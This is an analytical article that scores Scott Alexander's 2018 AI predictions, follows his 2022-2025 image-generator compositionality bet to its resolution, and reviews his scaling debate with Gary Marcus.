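# Scott Alexander's AI predictions and how they fared, 2018 to 2026

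## The 2018 predictions for 2023 and how they scored

Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist whose essays on medicine, politics, philosophy and artificial intelligence are widely read by people who forecast technology. He began publishing them on the blog Slate Star Codex in February 2013. He took the blog down in June 2020 because a New York Times reporter planned to print his full name, and he started its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in January 2021. Both blogs belong to the rationalist community, a loose network of blogs, forums and meetups around the website LessWrong, whose members like to assign probabilities to their beliefs and bet on them.

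Every year from 2014 to 2021, Alexander published a list of predictions with a probability for each, and later scored it himself, fairly informally. In Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions*, he redacted items about his private life and threw out those that had turned out to be confusing or that depended on a condition that was never met. He didn't publish the 2021 list until April of that year, as he admitted in a post carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022). He made and scored predictions because everyone gets some things wrong. He argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that the best a reader can hope for is a commentator with a good win-loss record, and that most pundits never state a forecast clearly enough to have one.

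One way to measure such a record is calibration, the match between stated probability and frequency. About 70% of the things a forecaster puts at 70% should happen. Checking this takes many predictions, sorted into bins, and Alexander rounds his numbers to fit. In a comment under the 2018 list, he put the chance that Donald Trump would run again at about 66%, and the chance of winning if he ran at 35% to 40%. Together these give about a 25% chance of winning, but he published 20% "given the bins". His readers argue every year over the 50% bin, where the share of predictions that come true means little. Someone who gives 50% to a statement also gives 50% to its opposite, so which of the two counts as the prediction depends only on the wording.

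The Brier score needs no bins. Write the stated probability as a number *q* between 0 and 1, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the difference. The average over all the predictions is the score. Lower is better. Always saying 50% earns 0.25, and saying 100% about something that fails to happen costs a full point on that item. The squaring makes honesty pay. If an event really has probability *p*, a forecaster who states *q* can expect a score of

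$$(q - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

The second term is luck, and no choice of *q* changes it. The first term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so nobody gains on average by shading a forecast up or down. Alexander later ran a public contest with prizes for the best Brier scores. Entrants rated fifty questions about 2023 with whole numbers from 1 to 99 (jbreffle, 2024, *ACX 2023 prediction contest*).

### Seven items about AI

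By early 2018 Alexander had tired of one-year prediction lists because little changes in a year. On 15 February 2018, the fifth anniversary of his blog, Slate Star Codex, he made predictions for the next five years and set 15 February 2023 as the date for grading them. *Five More Years* (2018) begins with AI and also covers the European Union, cryptocurrency, genetics and Moon landings.

He gave an 80% chance that an average person would be able to hail a self-driving car in at least one US city, and 30% that they could do so in at least five of the ten largest. He gave 10% to self-driving trucks having replaced at least 5% of US truck drivers, and 30% to an average person being able to buy a self-driving car for less than $100,000. He gave 70% to AI beating a top human player at StarCraft, a strategy game in which players command armies in real time. He put 80% on the survival of the Machine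 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian nonprofit that had long warned of danger from advanced AI. Finally, he gave 50% to AI risk as a field feeling more widely accepted than in 2018, 40% to it feeling about as accepted, and 10% to it feeling less so.

Four of the six yes-or-no items concern self-driving vehicles, a natural focus at the time. The essayist Gwern recalled that 2018 was supposed to be the year of the self-driving car. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had promised a full public launch but repeatedly failed to deliver it. About a month after Alexander's post, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Gwern called self-driving cars the biggest disappointment in AI "by far".

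Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, provides a useful comparison for Alexander's numbers. He answered most of the same questions within days because he wanted to encourage numerical long-term forecasts. He gave the six yes-or-no items probabilities of 80, 40, 60, 60, 70 and 90%. The two men agreed about robotaxis in one city and about StarCraft. They disagreed sharply about trucks and about cars for sale, where McCluskey thought success more likely than not.

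### What had happened by February 2023

Alexander had given himself a 90% chance of remembering to grade the list publicly in 2023. He did so that February, in a post that also made new predictions for 2028. The outcomes of the AI items can be checked without relying on his grades. Some of the evidence comes from McCluskey, who had a reason to dispute Alexander's grades, and most of the rest is public record.

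Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the general public in part of greater Phoenix in October 2020, and during 2022 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began selling night-time rides in San Francisco. Anyone with the app could ride. The first item is therefore true. The second is plainly false, because Phoenix is the only one of the two among the ten largest US cities, and even counting both falls well short of five.

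On the forum The Motte, the user who started a thread also called *Five More Years* judged Alexander's technological predictions too optimistic and singled out space travel and self-driving vehicles. The criticism seems wrong for the vehicles, because three of his four predictions about them were at 30% or below. He expected those things not to happen, and they did not. The industry had been far more hopeful. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, had published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 to cool what looked like irrational exuberance, and he reviewed them five years later in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks 2023). By then, none of the companies' own dated promises about self-driving had come true, and Brooks expected even slower progress than before.

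Self-driving trucks had clearly not replaced 5% of American truck drivers. That would have been roughly 100,000 people, and driverless freight in early 2023 was still limited to pilot projects. The prediction about self-driving cars for sale is less clear-cut. By late 2022 any Tesla owner in North America could buy a package named "Full Self-Driving", and the car and package together cost well under $100,000. But the driver still had to watch the road and be ready to take over, so it was not a self-driving car in the ordinary sense. McCluskey agreed, even though the other reading would have improved his own score. In Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions* (2023), nine days after the deadline, he conceded that he had done "much worse than Scott on 3 and 4", the trucks and the cars for sale, with little difference on the rest.

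Alexander's StarCraft prediction came true early. In January 2019 DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professional players 5–0 each. One of them, who plays as MaNa, then won a live game against a version with a more restricted view of the map. By October 2019 a later version ranked above 99.8% of the game's ranked human players. Whether MaNa counts as "a top human player" is debatable, since he was a strong professional but not a world champion. Alexander's wording required only a win, but there was also an argument about what kind of victory it was. The blogger Irpan pointed out that chess and Go programs could only become superhuman by finding better moves, whereas a StarCraft program can also win by executing its moves better.

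MIRI still existed in 2023. Its director, Nate Soares, signed an open letter that March calling for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems. Alexander noted the signature in a links post the following month, and an online index to Alexander's blog reproduces the post in its *Gary Marcus* entry.

The item on the acceptance of AI risk was subjective, as Alexander's wording acknowledged ("subjectively feels"). "More" is the sensible answer. Nine days after the deadline, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a statement on how it meant to handle human-level AI safely. Alexander was scathing about the company's conduct but thought the statement was very good. Still, he was scoring his own forecast, and nobody could have proved to a sceptic in mid-February 2023 that the answer had to be "more".

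### The score

With items 1, 5 and 6 true and the others false, the arithmetic is short.

| Item | Alexander | McCluskey | Happened? | Alexander's squared error | McCluskey's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robotaxi in one US city | 80% | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2. Robotaxis in five of the ten largest | 30% | 40% | No | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 3. 5% of truck drivers replaced | 10% | 60% | No | 0.01 | 0.36 |
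| 4. Self-driving car under $100,000 | 30% | 60% | No | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 5. AI beats a top StarCraft player | 70% | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 6. MIRI still exists | 80% | 90% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Sum | | | | 0.36 | 1.02 |
| Mean (Brier score) | | | | 0.06 | 0.17 |

A mean of 0.06 is very good. It is the best possible score with those six probabilities, because every item fell on the side that Alexander thought more likely. It is also better than he should have expected. If his probabilities were exactly correct, the first term of the formula above is zero and the second averages 0.17 over the six items, so his expected score was 0.17. If the six events were also independent, the chance of all of them falling his way was about one in five. The result fits a forecaster who was well calibrated and somewhat lucky, but it fits an underconfident one equally well, and six items are too few to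 tell which he was.

The events were also not independent. A robotaxi service in five big cities implies one in at least one city, and the truck and car items both depend largely on how fast driverless vehicles move past the pilot stage. Those two items account for 0.62 of the 0.66 difference between Alexander's and McCluskey's summed errors. Unlike McCluskey, Alexander thought self-driving would spread slowly, and he was right. He deserves credit for that, since many well-informed people were wrong about it in 2018, but the two items are in effect a single test of that opinion, which the table counts twice.

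Scores on a small list can also depend heavily on the wording of one item. If a lenient judge accepts the Tesla package as a self-driving car, Alexander's score worsens from 0.06 to 0.13 and McCluskey's improves from 0.17 to 0.14, which removes nearly the whole gap between them. If a strict judge rules that a service confined to parts of a city is not one "an average person can hail", Alexander scores 0.16. McCluskey's concession settles the Tesla question for practical purposes, but a list of a hundred items would not have needed it.

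Alexander chose the questions himself, and a Brier score depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Most established nonprofits survive five years, so anyone who gave MIRI a high probability of surviving would have scored well on that question. His 0.06 can therefore be compared only with McCluskey's score on the same six questions, not with scores from other lists or contests.

The item on AI risk is not in the table because it has three options. The usual way to score such an item is to square the gap between each option's probability and the outcome, then add the squares. Scores run from 0 to 2, and lower is better. With "more" as the outcome, Alexander scores 0.42 and McCluskey, who had said 60/30/10, scores 0.26. An even three-way split would have scored 0.67. McCluskey was therefore a little ahead on the one item about how people would regard AI.

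Scoring the AI items separately also makes Alexander look better. In the same 2018 list he gave a 1% chance to a substantial overturning of Roe v. Wade, the Supreme Court decision that protected abortion rights, and the Court overturned it in June 2022. The squared error on that prediction is 0.98, nearly three times the sum for all six AI items. McCluskey had also given it 1%. He called Alexander's performance on American policy generally "crappy" and his own slightly better, but ranked himself a bit behind Alexander over the whole list.

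In a post about his own contest, carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast as *Who Predicted 2023?*, Alexander explained that combining the guesses of 3,300 people gives a forecast reliably better than all but a handful of them. He was wary of reading much into who finishes first, since the winner may have skill or may just have had a good year. His *Through a Glass Darkly* revisits a broader test of AI forecasting, a 2016 survey in which the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when machines would fold laundry, write high school essays and do many other tasks. With that many people and tasks, one correct guess about trucks would barely affect the overall results.

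### The forecasts without numbers

Alexander gave no probability for most of what he wrote about AI in 2018, and people now find that part either prescient or badly wrong, depending on which sentence they pick. He expected AI to keep doing astonishing things and the public to remain unimpressed. Programs would win at harder and harder games, and people would call it a parlor trick. Translation would become outstanding, and people would say that language was only a formal system. If AI could produce images "and even stories" in response to a prompt, everyone would agree that this was nothing like real art.

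The achievements Alexander described did arrive. His line about images and stories is striking because he wrote it four years before the public had good image generators. But it is an "if" clause with no odds attached, so it shows only that he thought the possibility worth imagining, which is weaker than a forecast.

Alexander went too far in predicting that people would shrug off AI's achievements. He expected "nobody being willing to say the spectacular achievements signify anything broader", and added that nothing before 2023 would encourage anyone to change their mind. Taken literally, this was false well before the deadline, and Alexander himself is a counterexample. In a June 2022 essay, he argued that nothing seen so far had disproved the scaling hypothesis, and that much of the evidence supported it. This is the view that larger models with more data and computing power will fix most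 AI failures without a fundamentally new design. "At this point I will basically believe anything", he wrote. Forecasters also changed their expectations. On Metaculus, a site that pools predictions, the expected date for superintelligence moved from about 2043 in 2022 to 2031 by early March 2023, a jump that Alexander thought somewhat overdone.

Read more loosely, Alexander's prediction was partly right. The same June 2022 essay contains the remark that a program able to switch between poetry and chess "still seems like a clever parlor trick", almost word for word the reaction he had predicted from others. Dismissal was still common, but it took a form closer to the one McCluskey had predicted. McCluskey wrote in 2018 that people who wanted to deny that AI was nearing human level would point to its dumb mistakes, and that hardly anyone would debate whether translation was a good test of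 understanding. By 2022 Alexander was describing that pattern himself, in which a new model impresses everyone, then somebody, "usually Gary Marcus", a cognitive scientist and critic of the field, shows that it fails at trivial tasks. An argument of that kind led to Alexander's bet on image generators.

The grade for the next claim, that AI safety would hold about the same share of "the public imagination" as in 2018, depends heavily on timing. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eleven weeks before the grading date. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot eight days before that date, and GPT-4 came out a month after it. A grader in early November 2022 could have passed the claim with little hesitation. In mid-February 2023 it was doubtful, because the public was talking about AI constantly, but mostly about homework and search engines. By April it was clearly false. The pause letter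 had 30,000 signatures by Alexander's count, and he said he was "pretty surprised". He and others who worried about AI had always imagined that only a disaster would get the public's attention, but a very good chatbot got it instead. A yes-or-no grade can't show that he was right, or close to it, at the deadline but wrong about the trend.

His claim about jobs held up best. He predicted that before 2023 there would be no "Truckpocalypse" and no obvious sign of large-scale technological unemployment, only an academic debate that might show something "if you crunch the numbers just right". US unemployment soared in 2020 because of the pandemic, but by January 2023 it was 3.4%, the lowest since 1969. McCluskey had given a 70% chance to a recession that would push unemployment above 6%, which happened, and an 80% chance that by 2023 he would believe technological unemployment was accelerating.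 He later wrote on Bayesian Investor that he had been "very wrong" about the causes. Alexander deserves less credit for adding that everyone would tell him he was wrong and that they would be misreading other trends, since this explains away contrary evidence in advance. The unemployment figures are clear enough to support his prediction without that caveat.

Near the end of the post, "just for fun", Alexander gave an 80% chance that he had totally missed the most important trend of the next five years. The obvious candidates are the pandemic and AI. He did not foresee COVID-19, but he had written that if a global catastrophe came in those years, it would involve infectious disease, and that even a small scare would set off a massive, panicked response. He foresaw what AI would achieve but misjudged how people would react. Neither looks like a total miss, but the prediction can't be scored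 because he set no test for "most important" or "totally".

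## The image-generation bet, from the 2022 claim of victory to the 2025 win

Alexander's bet on image generators grew out of a decorating project. In May 2022 he wanted a twelve-part stained glass design showing the virtues of rationality, which he could print on film and stick to a window. A friend let him use DALL-E 2, a new OpenAI program that turned a written prompt into ten pictures. He reported on Astral Codex Ten that it handled easy subjects well, including a convincing window of Charles Darwin studying finches, but did badly with unusual combinations. When he added a moose to the prompt for the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who had owned one, Brahe began to look like Santa Claus. When he asked for a woman in a library with a raven, the picture lost its stained glass style and showed a window in the library instead.

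DALL-E 2 lacked compositionality, the ability to combine parts correctly. Suppose someone asks for a red sphere on a blue cube, beside a yellow pyramid, all on a green table. There are 24 ways to assign the four colours to the four objects, and only the word order and grammar show which is right. DALL-E 2 usually included most of the colours and shapes but combined them incorrectly. Surge AI, a company that pays people to label data and rate the output of AI systems, saw the same problem when it asked for a red cat sitting on a blue dog while a black pig flew overhead. None of the pictures had a blue dog, and in two of them the cat sat on the pig.

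Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model, the part of the system that interprets the prompt, would fix most of DALL-E 2's failures, and he expected such problems to go away "with a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor disagreed, and thought that DALL-E 2 failed because it had no internal model of the world and that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence. Vitor offered to bet on it.

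### The terms

Alexander first offered $100 that an AI would manage a single picture, the woman with the raven, before 2025. Vitor wanted three successes out of five prompts of similar complexity, so Alexander wrote five. The comments on Astral Codex Ten preserve what they agreed. On 1 June 2025 they would take the best image generator of the day, with Alexander choosing which, and give it these prompts (slightly shortened here):

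1. Stained glass: a woman in a library, a raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
3. Digital art: a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The generator would make ten images for each of the five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one image had the scene "correct in every particular". The loser would pay $100. Gwern would judge any disagreement, with another user, Cassander, as backup. If neither bettor could get access to the best model, they would look at its public demonstrations, and the loser would pay only if they agreed on what those showed.

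These terms are generous in one way and harsh in another. Three good pictures out of fifty are enough to win, but a single wrong detail spoils a picture. The fox prompt, for instance, makes six demands: a 3D render, an astronaut, outer space, a fox, the astronaut holding the fox, and lipstick on the fox. If a generator meets each demand with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten images is perfect is

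$$1 - (1 - r^6)^{10}$$

With *r* at 60% this comes to 38%. A judge who overlooks one of the six demands raises it to 55%, and a better generator, with *r* at 80%, raises it to 95%. Real errors are not independent, so these numbers only illustrate how much of a score can come from the judge.

### The scores

Between June 2022 and June 2025, Alexander and others tried the prompts on eight generators.

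| Date | Generator | Score | Scored by | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | 0/5 | Alexander | None |
| September 2022 | Imagen (Google) | 3/5 | Alexander | Cat, llama, farmer |
| September 2022 | Parti (Google) | 2/5 | Alexander | Not specified |
| September 2022 | Stable Diffusion (Stability AI) | 0/5 | Alexander | None |
| Autumn 2022 | Imagen, same images | 1/5 | Ten paid raters | Cat |
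| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) | 2/5 | Five paid raters | Cat, farmer |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | 0/5 | Five paid raters | None |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 (Google) | 3/5 | Alexander | Cat, llama, farmer |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 (Google) | 4/5 | A LessWrong user | All but the raven |
| 1 June 2025 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 5/5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing | All |

### The claim of victory

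In September 2022, Alexander announced that he had won in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google had not released Imagen or Parti to the public. According to a reply that Marcus (2022) appended to his criticism of the claim, *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Alexander had been "begging for someone" to run his prompts, and a Google employee got permission to do so. Parti nearly equalled Imagen, but it produced a correct picture for a third prompt only on its eleventh try.

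Google did not allow Imagen to depict people, so Alexander replaced every human in the prompts with a robot. The best attempt at the farmer was a robot in a little hat. Alexander counted it, reasoning that a robot farmer is harder to draw than a farmer and that the robot had not been part of the original bet. In the same post he was stricter with DALL-E 2, which had drawn a farmer in front of a cathedral. He said he would pass that image if he were being kind, but he was being unkind. Without the farmer, Imagen would have had only two out of five, too few to win the bet.

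Many readers objected in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. Some thought that a different prompt should not count. Others suspected that replacing the man with a robot had made the cat prompt easier. Generators tend to put the top hat on the man because pictures of men in top hats are common, while pictures of robots in them are rare. One reader tried a reworded prompt on a much weaker program, DALL-E mini, and got two correct pictures out of nine with a robot and none out of nine with a man. But another made eight robot pictures with DALL-E 2, and the robot wore the hat in all of them. The swap may have helped Imagen, but it was not enough for DALL-E 2 to put the hat on the cat.

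Alexander's later account of the swap differs from his earlier one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, he wrote that "we agreed that robots could stand in for humans". The June 2022 terms contain no such clause, and in September 2022 he described the robots as "not-in-the-original-bet". He and Vitor may have agreed on them between June and September, but he didn't mention an agreement in the September post, where it would have helped his case most.

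### Surge's raters and the retraction

Edwin Chen, who ran Surge, a company that sells human ratings, stepped in as the argument grew. The bet's terms gave him no role, and an article about the bet was good publicity for Surge. But he had no obvious reason to want Alexander to lose. He called himself an AI optimist and expected models to get all five prompts right soon.

Surge AI first showed its raters the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. None of the guesses mentioned a farmer or a cathedral, or placed the llama's bell on its tail. Then ten raters saw each picture with its prompt and judged whether it was accurate. Nine approved the best cat picture, while the tenth thought it didn't look like an oil painting or a factory. Five accepted the best llama picture and five rejected it. Some of those who rejected it thought the supposed bell was a globe or doubted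 it was attached to the llama, while others thought the rider looked more like a teenager than a child. None of the ten thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and they thought most of the basketballs looked orange.

Surge concluded that only the cat clearly passed and that the llama was arguable. Chen was firmer in 2024, writing that none of the llamas had a bell on its tail. The llama could not have changed the result, since it would have given Imagen only two passes. If anything, Surge was lenient, because its raters judged whether a picture was accurate overall. A judge who insisted on "every particular" might have sided with the rater who saw no factory and failed the cat as well.

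Surge also had twenty raters compare Imagen's pictures with new ones from DALL-E 2, without telling them which program had made which. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two. They slightly preferred DALL-E 2 on the farmer prompt, where Alexander had judged that Imagen succeeded and DALL-E 2 failed. This counts against his claim that Imagen had made a clear advance on that prompt.

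Surge's article gives the stake as $3,000, which is almost certainly wrong. The original thread and Alexander's settlement post both give it as $100.

On 8 October 2022, less than four weeks after the announcement, Alexander added an entry to Astral Codex Ten's *Mistakes*, his public list of serious errors. He wrote that Chen had surveyed "a lot more people", who on average did not think enough of the images matched, and concluded, "I retract my claim to have won". Under the terms of the bet, he could have asked Gwern for a ruling instead. The terms also set the test for 1 June 2025, with no provision for winning early, so strictly speaking he could not have won yet.

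### Forecasters expected a win in 2023

Alexander's prediction contest for 2023 included a question on whether any model would win the bet by the end of that year. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) required Chen to be satisfied, and opened in December 2022, ten weeks after the retraction. Its 85 forecasters gave a combined probability of 90%. The answer was no, so the combined forecast had a squared error of 0.81.

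Alexander wrote in 2025 that prediction market users had given the win only a 62% probability, but he did not name the market. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) showed two markets, one on Metaculus and one on Manifold, where people bet with play money. The 62% may be Manifold's figure, or it may come from a different date than the 90%. In either case, the forecasters were too optimistic about the models or underestimated how strict Chen would be.

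For the January 2024 test, Chen gathered ten images per prompt from both DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, and five raters judged them. All fifty Midjourney images failed. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine of ten images and the farmer in two. It got no llama or raven right, but two of its fox images came close, and a success on that prompt would have won the bet. In one, the fox wore lipstick but seemed to float in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but it was unclear whether the fox wore lipstick. Chen showed both images to people who had not seen the prompt. One said the second fox had a cherry in its mouth, and another saw a tongue.

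Alexander reported the verdict in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 311* that the models were "not quite there". Some users of the prediction markets were furious with Chen.

### The win

By December 2024 Google's Imagen 3 had put the bell on the llama's tail. Alexander scored it at three out of five, enough to win. A LessWrong user gave it four out of five, using four images per prompt instead of ten. The two disagreed about whether the fox was wearing lipstick. Alexander tried to reach Chen for a ruling, got no answer, and decided to let the bet run to its deadline.

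GPT-4o's results were much less open to dispute. On 1 June 2025 it produced all five scenes on the first try, in the right styles and with humans instead of robots. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won the bet" and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten still thought the ball was orange, but counting that scene as a failure would only have lowered the score to four out of five. One reader wondered whether developers had trained their models on the five prompts, which had been public for three years. Someone who appears to be Alexander replied that the models did about as well on other prompts of the same difficulty.

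Astral Codex Ten gives GPT-4o's release date as May 2025, which appears to be a mistake. OpenAI released the model in May 2024. In March 2025, about two months before the deadline, it added the image generation that won the bet.

### Four forecasts with different deadlines

Alexander won the bet, but it was one of several forecasts he made about these failures within a few weeks, and the ones with shorter deadlines did worse. He gave none of them a probability, so they can't be included in a Brier score. The even stakes suggest only that he thought he would probably win by June 2025.

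Alexander originally expected success within "a few months". By his own scoring in September 2022, this had come true, perhaps even before he wrote it, since Google had announced Imagen that May. Under strict judging, DALL-E 3 failed Chen's test after nineteen months, and the system that satisfied Gwern arrived after thirty-four. If "a few months" means six at most, Alexander was wrong by more than two years. Counting Imagen 3 as the first success makes little difference. He had already softened the claim while negotiating with Vitor, saying he had called a few months "possible", although the original post said he expected it.

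Alexander made another forecast in *My Bet*, the June 2022 Astral Codex Ten post explaining why he had accepted the wager. Jokingly calling himself a "dumb pattern-matcher", he extrapolated from earlier models that "in a year or two" OpenAI would release a DALL-E-3 that was much bigger but otherwise basically the same, and that it would solve all of these problems. OpenAI released DALL-E 3 about sixteen months later, so he had the name and timing right, but the model succeeded on only two of his five prompts.

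The remaining forecast was Alexander's first offer to Vitor, a $100 bet that an AI would get the raven picture right before 2025. DALL-E 3 failed that prompt in all ten attempts. Imagen 3 failed it in December 2024, according to both people who scored it, and no confirmed success from before the end of that year is known. If Vitor had accepted the first offer instead of asking for three out of five prompts, Alexander would probably have lost.

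## What the bet is cited to prove, and the objections

Alexander saw his bet with Vitor as one round in a longer argument about AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he described a cycle in which critics find trivial tasks that an impressive new AI fails, and argue that these tasks need true intelligence, which a mere pattern-matcher lacks. Within a few years a bigger pattern-matcher does them, and the critics make the same argument about slightly harder tasks.

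If that pattern holds, a list of current failures is poor evidence of what a method can never do. Alexander claimed no more than that. He allowed that language models might lack some essential part of intelligence, as Gary Marcus argued, but he objected that none of the failures on Marcus's lists had turned out to depend on such a part.

### Retesting GPT-2 and GPT-3

Alexander tested the idea on two of those lists. In January 2020 Marcus had published a set of prompts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had failed. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it answered 24. Alexander put nine of the failed prompts, word for word, to the newest version of its successor, GPT-3, and tried a similar example each time in case OpenAI had patched the published ones. He judged five answers right, two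 wrong and two arguable, for a score of five to seven out of nine.

Alexander marked the answers alone, and some of his decisions could have gone the other way. He passed an answer in which someone who grew up in Hamburg speaks fluent German but is not a native speaker. He also defended an answer in which a person from Trenton, New Jersey, speaks fluent Spanish, arguing that Americans who boast of being fluent in a language rarely mean English. When he reworded that prompt to ask for the person's likely first language, GPT-3 answered English. He also reworded a failed prompt about keys left in a pub, and got the right answer at the second attempt. He did not count the reworded prompts in his score.

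The other list came from an August 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review* by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, about the original GPT-3. In one of that model's stories, someone adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, drinks it and dies. In the newer GPT-3's version, the drinker survives. Alexander gave the newer model 4.5 out of six, including half a point for a story in which a lawyer wears a bathing suit to court but realises that this is not normal.

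Davis spotted a flaw in the method, which Marcus reported in *What does it mean when an AI fails* a day after Alexander's post. Alexander had retested only the questions that the old version got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the new version had started to get wrong. A program that answers at random and is right half the time will miss about fifty questions out of a hundred. If it is asked those fifty again, it will get about 25 right, which looks like great progress even though the program hasn't changed. It would also now miss about 25 of the questions it first got right, but those aren't retested. When Davis compared the two versions of GPT-3 on the full set of questions from the article, he found fewer absurd answers and some new successes, but also some backsliding, and a much smaller overall gain than Alexander's six questions suggested.

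Marcus did not dispute that GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger than GPT-2, was better. In comparing the two versions of GPT-3, Alexander called the newer one bigger, but it was probably the same size. Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on human demonstrations and ratings. Those six prompts are therefore some evidence that language models were improving quickly, but hardly any evidence that size was the reason.

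### The kind of failure or the particular example

Marcus's main reply was that the models now handled his examples but still had the weaknesses those examples illustrated. He agreed that any given question was now more likely to get a correct answer. But he and Davis had sorted the models' failures into kinds, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and he saw no sign that larger models had solved any of them. He thought the models still had no internal account of how the world works. He offered to bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find plenty of failures within a day.

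In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander turned the bet down because he expected to lose it. He and Marcus therefore agreed that in the near future old failures would disappear and Marcus would find new ones. They disagreed about whether this could continue until there were no failures left to find.

Marcus was right that the general ability matters more than the examples, but his proposed bet would have been a poor way to measure it, because a persistent critic with a day to spare can find "lots" of failures whether a program gets half of all questions wrong or only one in a hundred. Marcus made a firmer offer a few days later in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift*. He promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a future GPT-10 that differed from GPT-3 only in size could watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and tell people when to laugh.

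Alexander based his case for continued progress on the scaling hypothesis and referred readers to *Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020), which discussed it after the release of GPT-3. He compared parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. GPT-2 had about a billion and GPT-3 about 100 billion. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, a figure he called "irresponsible." By those numbers, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and could barely reason, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and did noticeably better. He could not see how anyone would conclude from this that a brain-sized network would fail.

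Two models are also too few to show that scaling would succeed, because improvement could level off at any point. Marcus cited BIG-bench, a large collection of tests on which models got steadily better at some tasks as they grew and hardly improved at others. Alexander called himself "close to 50-50" on whether scaling alone would produce the ability to model the world.

He was more confident that this ability was not a separate component that a mind either has or lacks. He thought people start with pattern-matching and build logic out of it, given enough brainpower, practice and schooling. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child had a world-model. He also described interviews by the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, in which Uzbek peasants declined to reason from premises about things they had not seen for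 themselves. One child is a tiny sample, but the example shows that making frequent silly mistakes doesn't prove that a mind can never learn to reason. Marcus replied that human weaknesses are the wrong standard, since nobody would call a machine intelligent for being as bad at arithmetic as people are.

Alexander then gave a 40% chance that the first AGI would involve no further paradigm shift, meaning that it would resemble the AI of 2022 about as closely as the AI of 2022 resembled that of 2015. He gave 66% to a weaker statement, that it would involve no shift centred on deliberately adding the symbolic systems Marcus favoured, which handle explicit facts and rules. Marcus put the chance that some shift was needed at 90%, where Alexander's figure implied 60%, and the chance that symbols would be part of it at 80%, where Alexander's implied 34%. Marcus accepted both statements as bets but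 named no stake. The bets can't be settled until most people agree that AGI exists, and even then someone will have to decide what counts as a paradigm shift.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a different objection in a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He doubted that each new GPT would avoid the blunders of the last, and said that even if it did, this would not show that human language works in the same way. GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion words, roughly 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children learn from about three years' worth. Engineers may not care about this difference, since aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and Alexander similarly wrote that an AI could be powerful or dangerous without thinking as people do. But Pinker's objection does matter for what Alexander later said about understanding.

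### What the 2025 win added

In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2025, Alexander used his victory to argue about the nature of understanding as well as the speed of progress. He wrote that there is no fundamental difference between matching patterns and understanding. In his account, minds and machines both move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and "real understanding" is just the name people give to pattern-matching once it reaches human depth.

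Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025). He agreed that Alexander had won the bet and that GPT-4o was much better than DALL-E 2, but objected to concluding from five prompts that AI had mastered compositionality. Alexander had invited the objection by opening his post with a description of the bet as one that AI would "master image compositionality". He had been more careful in September 2022, when he expressly declined to claim that Imagen had mastered it.

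As a counterexample, Marcus then asked GPT-4o to draw five figures on a stage, from left to right: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads, a child holding a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus found half a dozen clear failures of various kinds in under an hour.

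This disproves mastery, but the program could still be very capable. The stage scene has about thirteen separate requirements. If a generator meets each with 90% probability, independently of the rest, a picture will be perfect about 25% of the time, and four pictures in a row will all fail about 31% of the time. The same generator would have a 95% chance of producing at least one perfect picture in ten, which is all the bet required for each prompt. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation shows how Alexander could report a triumph and Marcus a failure after looking at the same program.

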